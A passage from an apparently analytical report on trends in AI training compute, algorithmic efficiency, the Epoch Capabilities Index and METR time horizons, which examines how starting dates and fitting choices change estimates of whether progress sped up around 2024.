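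The trend had already ended. Lyzhov (2021), in *"AI and Compute" trend isn't predictive of what is happening*, found that the compute used in the largest runs had doubled less than once between 2018 and 2021. At OpenAI's rate, it would have doubled about ten times. GPT-3, the largest model of 2020, used 1.5 times as much compute as AlphaGo Zero.

A later dataset, with roughly ten times as many systems as OpenAI's, showed a doubling time of close to six months. Epoch AI's *Compute trends across three eras of machine learning* (2022), a summary of the work by Sevilla and colleagues, concludes that many analyses based on OpenAI's figure had assumed growth about twice as fast as it was.

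OpenAI's choice of period was a far bigger problem than its small sample. When Sevilla and colleagues repeated the calculation for the same period with 31 models, they still got a doubling time of 3.7 months, with a range of 2.8 to 6.2. The period opened with a network trained on two graphics processors and closed with some of the most compute-intensive projects of the decade.

The fitted lines show how much those projects distorted the trend. The doubling time was 3.7 months up to December 2017 and 4.5 months from then to early 2022, but 5.7 months for the two periods together. The combined figure is longer than either because the fitted line drops by a factor of twenty between the periods, from 10²¹ FLOP at the end of the first to 5 × 10¹⁹ at the start of the second.

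Estimates of AlphaGo Zero's training compute differ by a factor of about 200. OpenAI's 300,000-fold increase from AlexNet to AlphaGo Zero implies about 1.4 × 10²³ FLOP for the later system, but Epoch AI lists it at 6.5 × 10²⁰ in a table of models since 2010. The gap probably depends on whether an estimate includes the games that the program played against itself to produce its training data, which took most of the computation. On the lower figure, compute grew about 1,400-fold between the two systems, doubling every 5.8 months. Two systems are too few to establish a trend, but the 300,000-fold figure seems to depend heavily on how OpenAI counted AlphaGo Zero's compute.

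At OpenAI's rate, doubling every 3.4 months, compute would have grown about 316 million-fold in eight years. At four times a year it would have grown 66,000-fold, and at five times a year 390,000-fold. Starting from OpenAI's implied figure for AlphaGo Zero and growing at OpenAI's rate, the largest run of late 2025 would have needed 4 × 10³¹ FLOP. The largest run Epoch AI knows of, for xAI's Grok 4, used about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, roughly 90,000 times less.

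The rate couldn't have lasted because the hardware would have become too expensive. OpenAI thought the largest runs of 2018 used hardware worth a few million dollars. If that figure was $5 million, chips delivered 49% more performance per dollar each year, and runs stayed equally long, then after eight years at the same rate a single run would have needed about $65 trillion of hardware. OpenAI put the whole world's annual spending on hardware at $1 trillion.

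### Compute growth up to late 2026

In 2024 Epoch AI repeated the analysis with three times as many estimates. The training compute of notable models grew by a factor of 4.1 a year from 2010 to May 2024, with a 90% range of 3.7 to 4.6. A simple exponential had a better (lower) BIC, a measure of fit that penalizes extra parameters, than a curve whose growth rate changed partway through. Epoch AI therefore found no good evidence of another break in the trend, though it couldn't rule out an acceleration.

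Compute for the ten largest models at each date, however, grew by a factor of 5.3 a year over the whole period but only about 4.2 a year after 2018. For these models, a trend with a bend scored 21 BIC points better than one without. Epoch AI tentatively suggests that early experiments were small compared with the hardware already available, so researchers could scale up quickly for a while. Runs above 10²² FLOP needed large dedicated clusters, which took longer to build.

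The training compute of notable language models grew by a factor of 9.5 a year between 2017 and 2024. Among the ten largest, growth slowed to a factor of about 5 a year around mid-2020. Language models had started far below the largest systems in other fields, and their growth slowed once they caught up. Someone who tracked only language models in 2020 could easily have mistaken this catching up for a new long-term pace for AI.

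The slower rate has predicted the compute of later models well. GPT-3 used 3 × 10²³ FLOP in 2020. If compute grew fourfold each year from there, the largest model would use 10²⁵ FLOP by the release of GPT-4 and 4 × 10²⁵ by the release of Google's Gemini Ultra in December 2023. Epoch AI estimates that these models used 2 × 10²⁵ and 5 × 10²⁵. A 3.4-month doubling time would have given about 3 × 10²⁶ for GPT-4, roughly 15 times Epoch AI's estimate.

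Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated on 5 November 2026, estimates that the compute used to train frontier language models has grown by a factor of 5 a year since 2020, doubling every 5.2 months. Training costs have risen by a factor of 3.5 a year, and performance per dollar spent on chips has risen 49% a year since 2023. Together, these imply that compute grows by a factor of about 5.2 a year (3.5 × 1.49), close to the measured rate. Higher spending therefore accounts for about three-quarters of the growth on a logarithmic scale.

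Developers increase training compute by using more chips, using faster chips and training for longer. For the ten largest models, Epoch AI attributes about 40% of the growth to more chips and about a third to longer training, which leaves roughly a quarter for faster chips. It expects training runs to reach their longest economical length by around 2027, which could slow the growth of compute.

### Old programs on new machines

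A record of compute doesn't show how well programs use it. In *A Time Leap Challenge for SAT-Solving*, Fichte, Hecher and Szeider (2020) studied this by running old solvers for Boolean satisfiability (SAT) problems on new computers and new solvers on old ones.

They took three solvers from 1996 to 2003 and three from 2016 to 2019. The old computer was a 1999 machine with a Pentium III processor, and the new one was a 2019 server. Each solver had 15 minutes for each of 200 problems and could use 512 megabytes of memory. Much of the work was recovering old software, because some source code had disappeared and one old solver no longer ran on any modern system. The table shows the average number of problems solved.

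| | 1999 computer | 2019 computer |
|---|---|---|
| Old solvers | 53 | 80 |
| New solvers | 94 | 191 |

New solvers on the old computer beat old solvers on the new one, by 94 problems to 80. But the two groups tie at 124 if we count every problem that at least one solver in the group solved. Fichte and colleagues conclude that better algorithms have mattered at least as much as better hardware.

The other two cells show that any such division depends on which change is counted first. Going from old solvers on the old computer to new solvers on the new one adds 138 problems. If we change the computer first, it adds 27 and the solvers then add 111, so hardware accounts for 20% of the gain. If we change the solvers first, they add 41 and the computer then adds 97, so hardware accounts for 70%. Neither order is more correct, because just over half of the gain comes from having both.

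Solvers differed widely in how much they gained from twenty years of better hardware. A solver called siege went from solving 37 problems to 93, but Grasp went only from 73 to 76. MapleSat19, which won the 2019 competition, solved 195 problems on the new computer and only 77 on the old one. Fichte and colleagues suspect that its developers tuned it to modern processors. The researchers also had to choose problems small enough for the 1999 computer, and they warn that other problems or solvers could give different results.

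Integer programming has a longer record. An integer program looks for the best plan under a set of limits when some quantities must be whole numbers, such as the number of aircraft on a route. Hernandez and Brown (2020), in *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, report that commercial solvers doubled in speed every 13 months for 21 years on a set of 1,892 problems, with the hardware held fixed. Progress looks smooth partly because the measure averages over so many problems. The measure also understates progress, because early solvers often hit the time limit and the extra time they would have needed isn't counted.

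*The Discrete Dantzig Selector* (2015), a statistics paper that relies on such solvers, reports a 780,000-fold speed-up from software between 1991 and 2015 and a speed-up of about 570,000-fold from hardware over nearly the same years. It multiplies the two to get 450 billion. Multiplying them assumes that the software could use all of the extra hardware and gained the same from it in every year. The SAT results give reason to doubt both assumptions. No single processor became 570,000 times faster in that time, so the hardware figure presumably describes large parallel machines.

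Koch and colleagues compared solvers from around 2001 with solvers from 2020 and found much smaller gains. Hardware had become about 20 times faster. Software had become about 9 times faster for linear programs, which have no whole-number requirement, and about 50 times faster for integer programs. A 50-fold gain in 19 years is a doubling every 40 months, a third of the pace in the longer record. Progress may have been faster in the 1990s. The comparison also can't give a ratio for problems that the old solvers never finished, which are the ones where software improved most. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), a paper by Anson Ho and others, summarizes Koch and colleagues' work as showing that hardware gains slowed in recent years while algorithms kept improving.

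*Measuring hardware overhang*, a 2020 LessWrong post, estimated that a modern version of Stockfish could match Kasparov's level at chess on a desktop computer from 1994, three years before Deep Blue beat him using a supercomputer. By that estimate, desktop computers were fast enough to play at that level well before anyone had written a program that could do it on them. Chess results from those years therefore reflect both the speed of the machines and the time it took to find better methods.

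Better algorithms often help more on larger problems. If a method needs n² steps and a new one needs n·log₂ n, the new one is about 100 times faster for n = 1,000 and about 50,000 times faster for n = 1,000,000. *Algorithmic progress in language models* cites a survey of many kinds of algorithms in which 30–43% had improved faster than hardware on problems of size one million. So the rate of software progress can depend on problem size, and a similar difficulty arises with neural networks.

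### Where the efficiency gains in neural networks came from

For each year after 2012, Hernandez and Brown looked for the smallest amount of training compute that matched AlexNet's accuracy in image recognition. By 2019 that amount had fallen 44-fold, so efficiency had improved by a factor of about 1.7 a year, doubling every 15 months. Doubling every two years, as in Moore's law, would have given an 11-fold improvement over the same seven years.

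Their measure can track progress only after a model has reached the target accuracy. In 2010 no known method could reach AlexNet's accuracy with a realistic amount of compute, so the measure leaves out the improvement that made that accuracy possible. It also covers only one fairly low level of performance. Ho and colleagues apply the same idea to many levels, using capability scores they had estimated from benchmarks. They look for models that match an earlier model's score with less compute, and for models that score higher with the same compute.

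*Algorithmic progress in language models* statistically analyzed hundreds of published models and estimated a much larger efficiency gain, about 22,000-fold between 2012 and 2023, or 2.5-fold per year. In the same analysis, training compute grew by about seven powers of ten and efficiency by a little over four, so compute accounts for somewhat more than 60% of the combined growth on a logarithmic scale.

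Newer models nearly always have both newer algorithms and more compute, so the effects of the two are hard to separate in past data. Whitfill argued in a 2025 critique that correcting for this could reduce the estimate about tenfold. The gain would then be about 2,200-fold, or roughly a doubling each year.

Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tried to find the 22,000-fold gain by experiment. They defined the gain from a new algorithm as f(C), where the new algorithm needs compute C/f(C) to match the performance the old one reaches with compute C. They took a small modern transformer, replaced its improvements with older methods one at a time, and measured how much more compute it then needed to predict text equally well.

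Most of the changes were each worth less than a factor of two. Multiplying the separate gains, including the one from replacing earlier networks with the transformer, gives a factor of 21.7, but together the changes were worth only 7.9. Multiplying gains exaggerates the total when improvements overlap. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that all the innovations they know of together give a gain of less than 100-fold at small scale, far short of 22,000-fold.

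They then trained models of different sizes to see whether the gains grew with scale. They mainly compared the transformer with the LSTM, the leading network for text before 2017, which reads one word at a time and carries a memory forward. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the transformer to reach a modest level of performance, and 29 times as much to reach a better one.

A little algebra shows how this can happen. Suppose the avoidable part of a model's error falls as a power of compute, aC^(−α) for the LSTM and bC^(−β) for the transformer, where β is larger than α. Setting the two errors equal gives

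f(C) = (a/b)^(1/β) · C^(1 − α/β)

The gain grows as a power of compute, with exponent 1 − α/β. If that exponent were 0.2, a hundredfold increase in compute would make the transformer's advantage 2.5 times larger. With compute growing fourfold each year, measured efficiency would improve by about 32% a year even without new inventions.

The gain from another improvement also depends on scale. In 2020, researchers at OpenAI recommended that developers put most additional compute into larger models and relatively little into more data. In 2022, a DeepMind team showed with a model called Chinchilla that model size and data should grow at the same rate. Following the 2020 advice wasted more compute as models grew, though little in small ones.

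Gundlach and colleagues extend these results to the compute levels of 2023 and account for a 3,360-fold gain over an LSTM. The transformer contributes a factor of 352 and the Chinchilla correction a factor of 3.7, together 88% of the total on a logarithmic scale. The total is about a seventh of 22,000 but above Whitfill's corrected figure. It leaves out better data (at most 3 times) and better ways of splitting text into pieces (1.7 times) because these estimates are too uncertain. If both multiplied the gain in full, the total would be about 17,000.

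The extrapolation is very long, so a small error in either exponent would change the total a great deal. The largest transformer in these experiments had 29 million parameters (adjustable connections), while GPT-3 has 175 billion, 6,000 times as many. Gundlach and colleagues also don't know which rule each developer used to divide compute between model size and data. The finding that the LSTM falls further behind as compute grows is more reliable than the figure of 352.

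If this is right, the annual rate of algorithmic progress depends on which model is the baseline. Compared with an LSTM, efficiency kept improving after 2017 because developers kept training larger transformers, but much of that improvement vanishes when the baseline is a 2017 transformer. Smooth exponential growth in algorithmic efficiency could therefore come from two inventions and a steady rise in spending. In that case, measured algorithmic progress would slow if compute stopped growing.

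### When compute and capability move separately

Training compute began growing faster around 2010, shortly before or during the speed-ups in speech and image recognition. Larger networks trained on more powerful hardware partly caused those speed-ups. But chess programs kept improving at roughly their old pace during those years. They relied on search and on formulas written by people, so the extra training compute made little difference to them.

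Developers can also use compute inefficiently, so more compute doesn't always produce a better model. At the scale of 2023, a developer who still followed the 2020 advice on model size would have needed about 3.7 times as much compute to reach the same performance as one who followed the later advice. A chart of training compute would rank the first developer's model higher, even though the two models performed equally well.

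An important new design can also appear well below the frontier of training compute. The original transformer, the design behind every later GPT model, took 0.089 petaflop/s-days to train (a petaflop/s-day is 8.64 × 10¹⁹ FLOP). OpenAI estimates that the version of Google's translation system that went into use a year earlier took 79 petaflop/s-days, almost 900 times as much.

Epoch AI finds that AI capabilities began improving faster in 2024, but its data show no matching speed-up in training compute. The best score on its capability index rose by 6 points a year for models without reasoning and has risen by 14 a year since the first reasoning models. Its dashboard gives a single growth rate for training compute, fivefold a year, for the whole period since 2020. Faster growth in the size of training runs therefore can't explain the change. Developers may have found better ways to use the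 same compute, or used more compute for experiments and for running models, which the series doesn't count. Part of the change may also come from how the index converts test results into points.

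## Composite indices of capability since 2021

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) combines many short-lived benchmarks into one record for language models released since 2023, and one analysis extended it back to December 2021. Most of the evidence that AI progress sped up in 2024 comes from the ECI and METR's time horizons.

### How overlapping results link the benchmarks

The index works because many models take several of the same benchmarks. Suppose model A has taken only an easy test, model C has taken only a hard one, and model B has taken both. If both tests follow the item response formula with a slope of 1, and the easy test has a difficulty of 0, four scores are enough to compare A with C:

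1. A scores 27% on the easy test, so its capability is −1.
2. B scores 88% on the easy test, so its capability is 2.
3. B scores 27% on the hard test, so that test's difficulty is one unit above B's capability, at 3.
4. C scores 73% on the hard test, so its capability is one unit above the test's difficulty, at 4.

C is therefore five units above A, although they have no test in common. B is the only link between them, so an error in its results also affects the estimates for the hard test and C. If B had scored 92% on the easy test, its capability would be 2.4, and the hard test and C would also move up by 0.4. The real index is fitted to the results of well over a hundred models at once, so most comparisons have several links. Ho and colleagues, who developed the method, still describe it as an early attempt.

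Epoch AI scores a model only if it has results on at least four benchmarks. It fixes the scale by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. Those models came out in June 2024 and August 2025, so the choice of scale sets the rate of progress between them at 17.7 points a year. Only the ratio between two periods' rates is meaningful. When the index began, a 5-point gain corresponded to roughly one doubling of METR's time horizon.

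Old scores can change because Epoch AI refits the whole index as new results arrive. In the table used for Epoch AI's first analysis of the trend, with data up to December 2025, Gemini 3 Flash scored 152.9 and GPT-5.2 scored 152.0. In the September 2026 table, GPT-5.2 is ahead, with 153.3 to Gemini 3 Flash's 151.7. Shifts of about a point can reorder models with similar scores, but they hardly affect a trend over several years.

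A score near the middle of a benchmark's range locates a model much more precisely than a score near the top. *A benchmark is a sensor*, a post on LessWrong, illustrates this with a toy model of the ECI, in which a score of 50% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath implies an ECI of 161.6, give or take 0.75, while 95% implies 176, give or take 4. According to the post, the exact curves rest on very simple assumptions, but the general pattern holds for any S-shaped curve because such curves flatten at the top.

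Some of the results used in the index come from developers, who may report only their best ones. Epoch AI also runs its own tests and collects scores from independent leaderboards, which publish both good and bad results. These sources don't solve the problem of developers training specifically for popular benchmarks. If developers have done more of that over time, the index has risen faster than the ability it is meant to measure.

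A single number also hides differences between skills. According to Epoch AI's *Alexander Barry* page, on the researcher who leads the index, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra topped the general index in September 2026 with 166, followed by Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 with 164. On a version that uses only software engineering benchmarks, Fable 5.1 led by 167 to 164. Most generations of Claude have done better at software engineering than their general score suggests, and worse at mathematics. When the record passes from one developer to another, the index rises, but the mix of skills behind it changes.

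### The bend in April 2024

The standard index leaves out models from before 2023 because they have few benchmark results. For its December 2025 analysis, Epoch AI relaxed the inclusion rules and added models from as far back as December 2021. It then fitted a bent line to the 17 models that had set a record, using the search over possible dates described earlier.

The best-fitting date for the change in slope was 8 April 2024. The frontier rose by 8.3 points a year before that date (90% range 6 to 11) and 15.5 points a year after it (13 to 18), or 1.85 times as fast. The analysis supports a faster pace, but the size of the increase is uncertain, since the 90% range for the ratio of the two slopes is 1.3 to 3.1.

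Across 2,000 bootstrap samples of the records, the bent line had the better BIC about 80% of the time, so the result depends somewhat on which models are in the record. The same method found a smaller speed-up, of 40%, in METR's time horizons, starting in October 2024.

### Four measures and eight curves

Epoch AI's broader study of April 2026 compared four measures:

- The first was the ECI, extended back to GPT-3.5 in March 2022.
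- The second was the natural logarithm of METR's 50% time horizon.
- The third was a mathematics index, built from results on individual questions in FrontierMath, MATH Level 5, practice papers for an American school competition, and a collection of recent contests called MathArena.
- The fourth was an index based on WeirdML V2, a benchmark in which models write code to solve unusual machine-learning problems.

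The two new indices use the same kind of item response formula as the ECI. Epoch AI first rescaled each WeirdML score so that guessing counts as 0 and the best achievable result counts as 1, because guessing earns partial credit on some tasks and even a perfect program would fall short of 100% on others. For example, if guessing gets 20% on a task and the ceiling is 90%, a raw score of 55% becomes 0.5.

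Epoch AI fitted eight curves to each measure. In the table, t is the time in years since the first observation.

| Curve | Formula | How the slope behaves |
|---|---|---|
| Single line | a + bt | Constant |
| Two separate lines | One line for reasoning models, one for all others | Can jump in level and change slope |
| Bent line | A straight line with at most one bend, chosen by BIC | Changes once, with no jump |
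| Log-augmented line | a + t(b + c ln t) | Rises, but more and more slowly |
| Quadratic | a + bt + ct² | Rises by the same amount each year |
| Power law | a + b(t + t₀)^p, with p above 1 | Rises at a rate set by p |
| Exponential | a + be^(ct) | Rises by the same percentage each year |
| Hyperbola | a + b/(t₀ − t) | Becomes infinite at the date t₀ |

The time horizon measure is the logarithm of the horizon, so the single line means the horizon grows exponentially, and the exponential curve means it grows faster than exponentially.

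Epoch AI then compared how well the curves predicted scores up to six months ahead, using the cross-validation and the four versions of the data described earlier.

On the ECI, the time horizon and the mathematics index, a single line did clearly worse than faster-growing curves. Separate lines for reasoning models and other models did best across the three. The line for reasoning models started higher and rose roughly two to three times as fast. Several smoothly accelerating curves did almost as well, so the precise growth rate remains uncertain.

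These three results are not independent. FrontierMath counts towards both the ECI and the mathematics index, and *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* argues that the ECI and the time horizon may share an artefact. All three measures also concentrate on programming and mathematics. Developers have worked especially hard to improve models in these fields, partly because computers can check the answers, which makes the fields well suited to reinforcement learning. Epoch AI warns that progress may not have sped up as much on tasks whose answers are harder to check.

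WeirdML V2 showed no speed-up, and a single line predicted its scores best. Epoch AI suggests this may be because a model gets only five attempts to submit working code and can't use outside tools, and recent reinforcement learning hasn't focused on working under such limits. If so, the faster pace depends partly on giving models more attempts and better tools.

The other explanation is that WeirdML has too little data, since it covers only about a year before reasoning models arrived. With four records a year that scatter by 3 points around the line, as in the earlier example, a slope measured over one year has a standard error of 5.2 points a year. A rise from 6 to 14 points a year would be about one and a half times that error, too small to detect reliably. WeirdML is therefore weak evidence that progress was steady, though it shows that the case for a general speed-up comes from a narrow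 range of tests.

### Reasoning models and all the others

In September 2026 Epoch AI used the standard index from 2023 onwards to fit separate lines to the records set by reasoning models and by other models. The 14 points a year mentioned earlier is the slope for reasoning models since September 2024. The 6 points a year is the slope for other models from GPT-4 (March 2023) to GPT-4.5 (February 2025).

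When OpenAI released o1-mini and o1-preview on 12 September 2024, the line for reasoning models was at 137.3 and the line for other models was at 132.6. This initial jump of about 4.7 points equals nine months of progress at the older pace. By November 2026, the extended line for reasoning models was about 21 points above the other. Less than a quarter of that gap came from the initial jump, and the rest came from the steeper slope.

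The jump may also explain why the December analysis put the bend in April, five months before the first reasoning models. That analysis used a continuous bent line, which couldn't represent a jump. The September analysis's two lines, extended backwards, cross in early February 2024, so a continuous line would tend to bend too early even if nothing had changed until September.

However, there is also evidence that progress sped up earlier. The slope of 6 points a year for other models depends heavily on GPT-4, the only one of that group's ten record-setters released before February 2024. Without GPT-4, the slope is 10.8 points a year, and the slope for reasoning models is only 1.3 times as steep. So models that Epoch AI doesn't classify as reasoning models were also improving quickly in 2024.

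One possible reason is that other changes in those months, such as the heavier use of reinforcement learning, may also have helped models that don't write out their reasoning. Another possibility is that 2023 was unusually slow because rivals needed about a year to catch up with GPT-4. Claude 3 Opus, the next model in the group to set a record, beat GPT-4 by only 0.3 points. If so, part of the later pace was a recovery from that slow year.

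During the reasoning period, the frontier rose at a nearly constant rate up to June 2026. It gained 14.8 points a year from o1-mini to GPT-5 and 14.9 from GPT-5 to Claude Fable 5. These scores therefore show no further speed-up in late 2025 or early 2026, at least among publicly available models.

### How the starting model changes the size of the speed-up

The size of any speed-up depends on how fast progress was before it, and the available record is short enough for the first model to make a large difference. Two calculations from Epoch AI's September table show this:

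1. GPT-4 scored 126.19 in March 2023, and GPT-4 Turbo scored 127.61 in April 2024. That is a gain of 1.42 points in 1.07 years, or 1.3 points a year.
2. Claude Fable 5 scored 162.48 in June 2026. From GPT-4 Turbo, that is a gain of 34.87 points in 2.17 years, or 16.1 points a year.

Progress would then have become twelve times as fast. But the first calculation depends almost entirely on GPT-4's score, which has a 90% interval of 120.8 to 130.1. At the low end, the earlier pace would be 6.4 points a year, and progress would have become 2.5 times as fast. At the high end, the frontier would have been falling before April 2024, so the ratio would have no useful meaning.

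The December data go back further. The next table shows bent lines fitted to the records in that data from three starting models, with the bend fixed at 8 April 2024. The last column gives the slope before the bend if the first model's true score is at either end of its 90% interval.

| First model | Points a year before the bend | Points a year after it | Ratio | Range for the earlier slope |
|---|---|---|---|---|
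| Gopher, December 2021 | 8.3 | 15.5 | 1.9 | 7.7 to 11.0 |
| GPT-3.5, March 2022 | 4.5 | 16.0 | 3.6 | 3.0 to 10.4 |
| GPT-4, March 2023 | 2.7 | 16.2 | 6.1 | −3.8 to 13.3 |

The first row reproduces Epoch AI's published result. The later slope is nearly the same in all three rows, but the earlier one falls by two-thirds as the starting date moves from December 2021 to March 2023.

Most of the difference comes from the first 14 weeks of data, when the frontier rose by almost 15 points between Gopher, a DeepMind model, and GPT-3.5. The earlier period looks fairly fast if the data include this rise and slow if they start just after it. The rise may not be real, because the 90% intervals for the first four record-setting models are 18 to 33 points wide and few models from those months have enough results to be included.

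How strong the evidence for a bend looks also depends on the starting model. With all 17 records, the bent line's BIC is 3.4 points better than the straight line's. With only the 13 records from GPT-4 onwards, it is about 14.5 points better, because this leaves out the early burst, which neither kind of line fits well. Starting later makes the bend clearer but leaves only three models for estimating the pace before it.

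Starting from an even less suitable model would remove the acceleration. The oldest models in the September table are from Meta's LLaMA family, released less than three weeks before GPT-4. The largest, LLaMA-65B, scored 109.7. Measured from there, the pace up to April 2024 is 15.9 points a year, almost exactly the later pace. Epoch AI starts with GPT-4 because it considers GPT-4 the first frontier model in the standard data. This is reasonable, since GPT-3.5, from a year before LLaMA-65B, scored about 9 points higher.

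The exact date of Gemini 1.5 Pro matters much less. The December table lists one version, dated May 2024, with a score of 132.3. The September table lists two versions, and only the one from September 2024 has a similar score. Correcting the date in the December record moves the bend by about a month, to May 2024, and leaves the ratio close to 2.

In every row of the table, the later slope is steeper than the earlier one, even at the ends of the intervals. The evidence for some speed-up is therefore much stronger than the evidence for a speed-up of any particular size. A doubling is a sensible central estimate, because the longest record and the September comparison both give about that figure. Neither rules out a considerably smaller or larger change.

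### The newest scores and the Bayesian revision

Epoch AI extended its September trend to the end of 2026, with a 90% interval for the next record on each date. The interval accounts for uncertainty in the index and the scatter of models around the trend line. For mid-September, the line was at 165.8, with an interval of 162.5 to 171.5. GPT-6 Astra scored 166, almost exactly on the line.

Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported in *The Epoch Brief* on 11 November that Claude Fable 5.2 had set the next record, with a score of 174. The trend for that week was 168.0, and Epoch AI expected a score between 164.5 and 174.1. The new score is therefore about five months ahead of the trend and near the top of that range.

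Adding Astra and Fable 5.2 to the line for reasoning models raises its slope from 14 to about 15 points a year, but this has no bearing on what happened in 2024. One high score isn't enough to tell whether a new break has begun, and Fable 5.2 may simply do well on the benchmarks in the index.

The comparison is also less exact than it looks, because Epoch AI changed its method a week before the announcement. *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model* (Barry, 2026) presents a version with better-justified estimates of uncertainty. According to Epoch AI's *Methodology* page, the index still uses item response theory but now combines it with Bayesian modelling. This produces a large set of plausible values for each capability and difficulty, instead of a single best value. Part of Fable 5.2's lead over the September trend could come from this change.

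Barry adds that the new version allows direct comparisons between models. This matters for measuring slopes, because two models' scores can share the same errors. If one benchmark inflates the scores of both GPT-4 and GPT-4 Turbo, for example, the gap between them may still be about right.

The effect could be large for the September intervals. The 90% margin on the yearly gain between those two scores is about 5 points either way if their errors are independent, but 2.7 points if the errors have a correlation of 0.8. To estimate this properly, researchers could fit a bent line to each of the Bayesian model's plausible sets of scores and count how often the later slope is steeper.

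*Epoch's newly Bayesian ECI is sensitive to how 100% scores are clipped* (Tim H, 2026) identifies a problem with how the new version handles perfect scores. A logistic curve approaches 100% but never reaches it, so a perfect score would imply infinite capability. The usual solution is to clip the score, which means replacing it with a slightly lower number. On a benchmark with a slope of 1, clipping to 99% puts a model 4.6 units above the benchmark's difficulty, while clipping to 99.9% puts it 6.9 units above. The choice should matter most for the newest models, which have the most near-perfect scores, so it could affect the slope of the recent trend more than that of the older one.

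All the estimates of the 2024 break above use the pre-revision index, and their intervals don't carry over to the new version. But removing the break would take a large change in the scores. For the pace between GPT-4 and GPT-4 Turbo to match the 16 points a year that followed, GPT-4 would have to score about 110 instead of 126. A score of 110 is more than 10 points below the bottom of GPT-4's 90% interval in the September table.

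## The length of tasks that AI agents complete, since 2019

METR's time horizon record starts with GPT-2 in February 2019, almost three years before the longest version of the ECI. The horizon measures tasks by the time a skilled person needs, not the time a model spends working. Models are usually several times faster than people at the tasks they can do.

### From human times to a doubling time

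People and models get the same instructions and the same automatic scoring. The calculation has five steps:

1. METR pays professionals in software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity to attempt each task against the clock. The task's length is the geometric mean of the successful times, so times of one hour and four hours give two hours.
2. Each model attempts each task about six to eight times, and a program marks every attempt as a pass or a fail.
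3. For each model, a computer fits the logistic curve introduced earlier, here written P = 1/(1 + (t/h)^β) for a task of length t. If a task belongs to a family of n similar ones, it counts with a weight of 1/√n, so that large families don't dominate.
4. The 50% horizon is h, because P is one half when t equals h. The 80% horizon is h × (1/4)^(1/β).
5. METR plots the logarithm of h against release dates for the models that set records, fits a straight line, and reads the doubling time from its slope.

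METR's figures for Claude Opus 4.6 correspond to a 50% horizon (h) of 12 hours and a slope (β) of about 0.6. On that curve, the model succeeds in 92% of attempts at 12-minute tasks, 80% at 72-minute tasks, 50% at 12-hour tasks and 40% at 24-hour tasks. Because the curve is so shallow, raising success on 12-hour tasks from 50% to 60% would double the horizon.

A 50% horizon describes a model's average success across tasks of that length, and its success rate on individual tasks can be much higher or lower. METR's results page, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, reports that GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third of tasks of 90 minutes to 3 hours, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

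The method uses release dates only in its last step. The exponential growth is therefore an empirical finding and isn't built into the method, as Nguyen and Fithian (2026) note in their statistical reanalysis, *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*.

### How the starting date changes the answer

In January 2026 METR published doubling times for three periods, using both its original set of 170 tasks and a revised set of 228. The last column shows the revised doubling times as yearly growth.

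| Models released since | Doubling time, original tasks | Doubling time, revised tasks | Growth per year, revised tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 196 days | 196 days | 3.6× |
| 2023 | 165 days | 131 days | 6.9× |
| 2024 | 109 days | 89 days | 17× |

The three periods in this table overlap and all end with the same fast-improving models, so the table doesn't by itself show a steady acceleration. Results for shorter periods also depend more on where the periods start. The next table shows doubling times between successive models, calculated from METR's revised horizons for five models.

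| From | To | Horizon in minutes | Days between | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, March 2023 | GPT-4 update, November 2023 | 3.5 to 3.6 | 237 | 16 years |
| GPT-4 update | Claude 3.7 Sonnet, February 2025 | 3.6 to 60 | 476 | 117 days |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | o3, April 2025 | 60 to 121 | 51 | 50 days |
| o3 | GPT-5, August 2025 | 121 to 214 | 113 | 137 days |

Data from early 2025 alone give a doubling time of 50 days, and data from the following summer alone give 137 days, but both figures are mostly noise. The 2024 row of METR's table covers a longer period, but it leaves out most of the flat stretch after GPT-4. Analysts who start a period where a chart turns upwards will find fast growth even if the upturn is due to chance.

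Comparing 89 days with 196 also understates any real change in pace, because the 196-day figure includes the fast years after 2024. A fair test has to fit both periods at once and account for the search over possible dates for the change.

### When the pace changed

Estimates of when growth sped up differ by about seven months. One forum analysis compared curves fitted to the logarithm of the horizon using AIC, which penalizes extra parameters less than BIC does. A bent line fitted better than a straight line or a parabola, with the bend in March 2024 for 50% horizons and April 2024 for 80% horizons. Epoch AI placed the bend in October 2024 and estimated the speed-up at 40%.

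The data are too sparse to date the bend much more precisely. Only four of the frontier models in the METR data that Ge and colleagues used came out between March and October 2024: GPT-4o, two versions of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and o1-preview. A small error in measuring any of them could move the estimated date by months.

The choice of date also affects the size of the speed-up. Placing the bend in October counts the quick gains of mid-2024 as part of the earlier pace, which makes the change look smaller. Epoch AI's data also ended in December 2025, before METR's revision made the recent trend steeper. The date matters for explaining the cause too, because a bend in March would come six months before the first reasoning models, while a bend in October would come a month after them.

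### A flat stretch between 2 and 30 minutes

METR's formula assumes that each doubling of a task's length makes it harder for a model by the same amount. Nguyen and Fithian replaced this assumption with a flexible curve shared by all 26 models in their data. They found that difficulty rises fairly steadily with length up to about 2 minutes and beyond about 30 minutes, but hardly changes in between. On tasks they had held back, their estimates beat the usual ones on all 12 measures. Much of the gain came from models with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes.

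Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. This raises a doubt about the break, because frontier models moved through the easier range mainly in 2024. GPT-4o had a horizon of about 5 minutes in May of that year, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet reached an hour the following February.

The flat stretch has little effect on METR's published series. Nguyen and Fithian also estimated each model's ability directly from its results on all the tasks, without converting it into minutes. After rescaling, these abilities match the logarithms of METR's horizons almost exactly (R² = 0.996). METR fits a straight line through all the tasks, which smooths over the flat stretch, so its series in effect plots ability. Any bend in the series is therefore also in the abilities, and the flat stretch can't explain it.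 If the abilities were converted into minutes with the more accurate curve, the climb from 2 to 30 minutes would look even steeper.

### What the revisions changed

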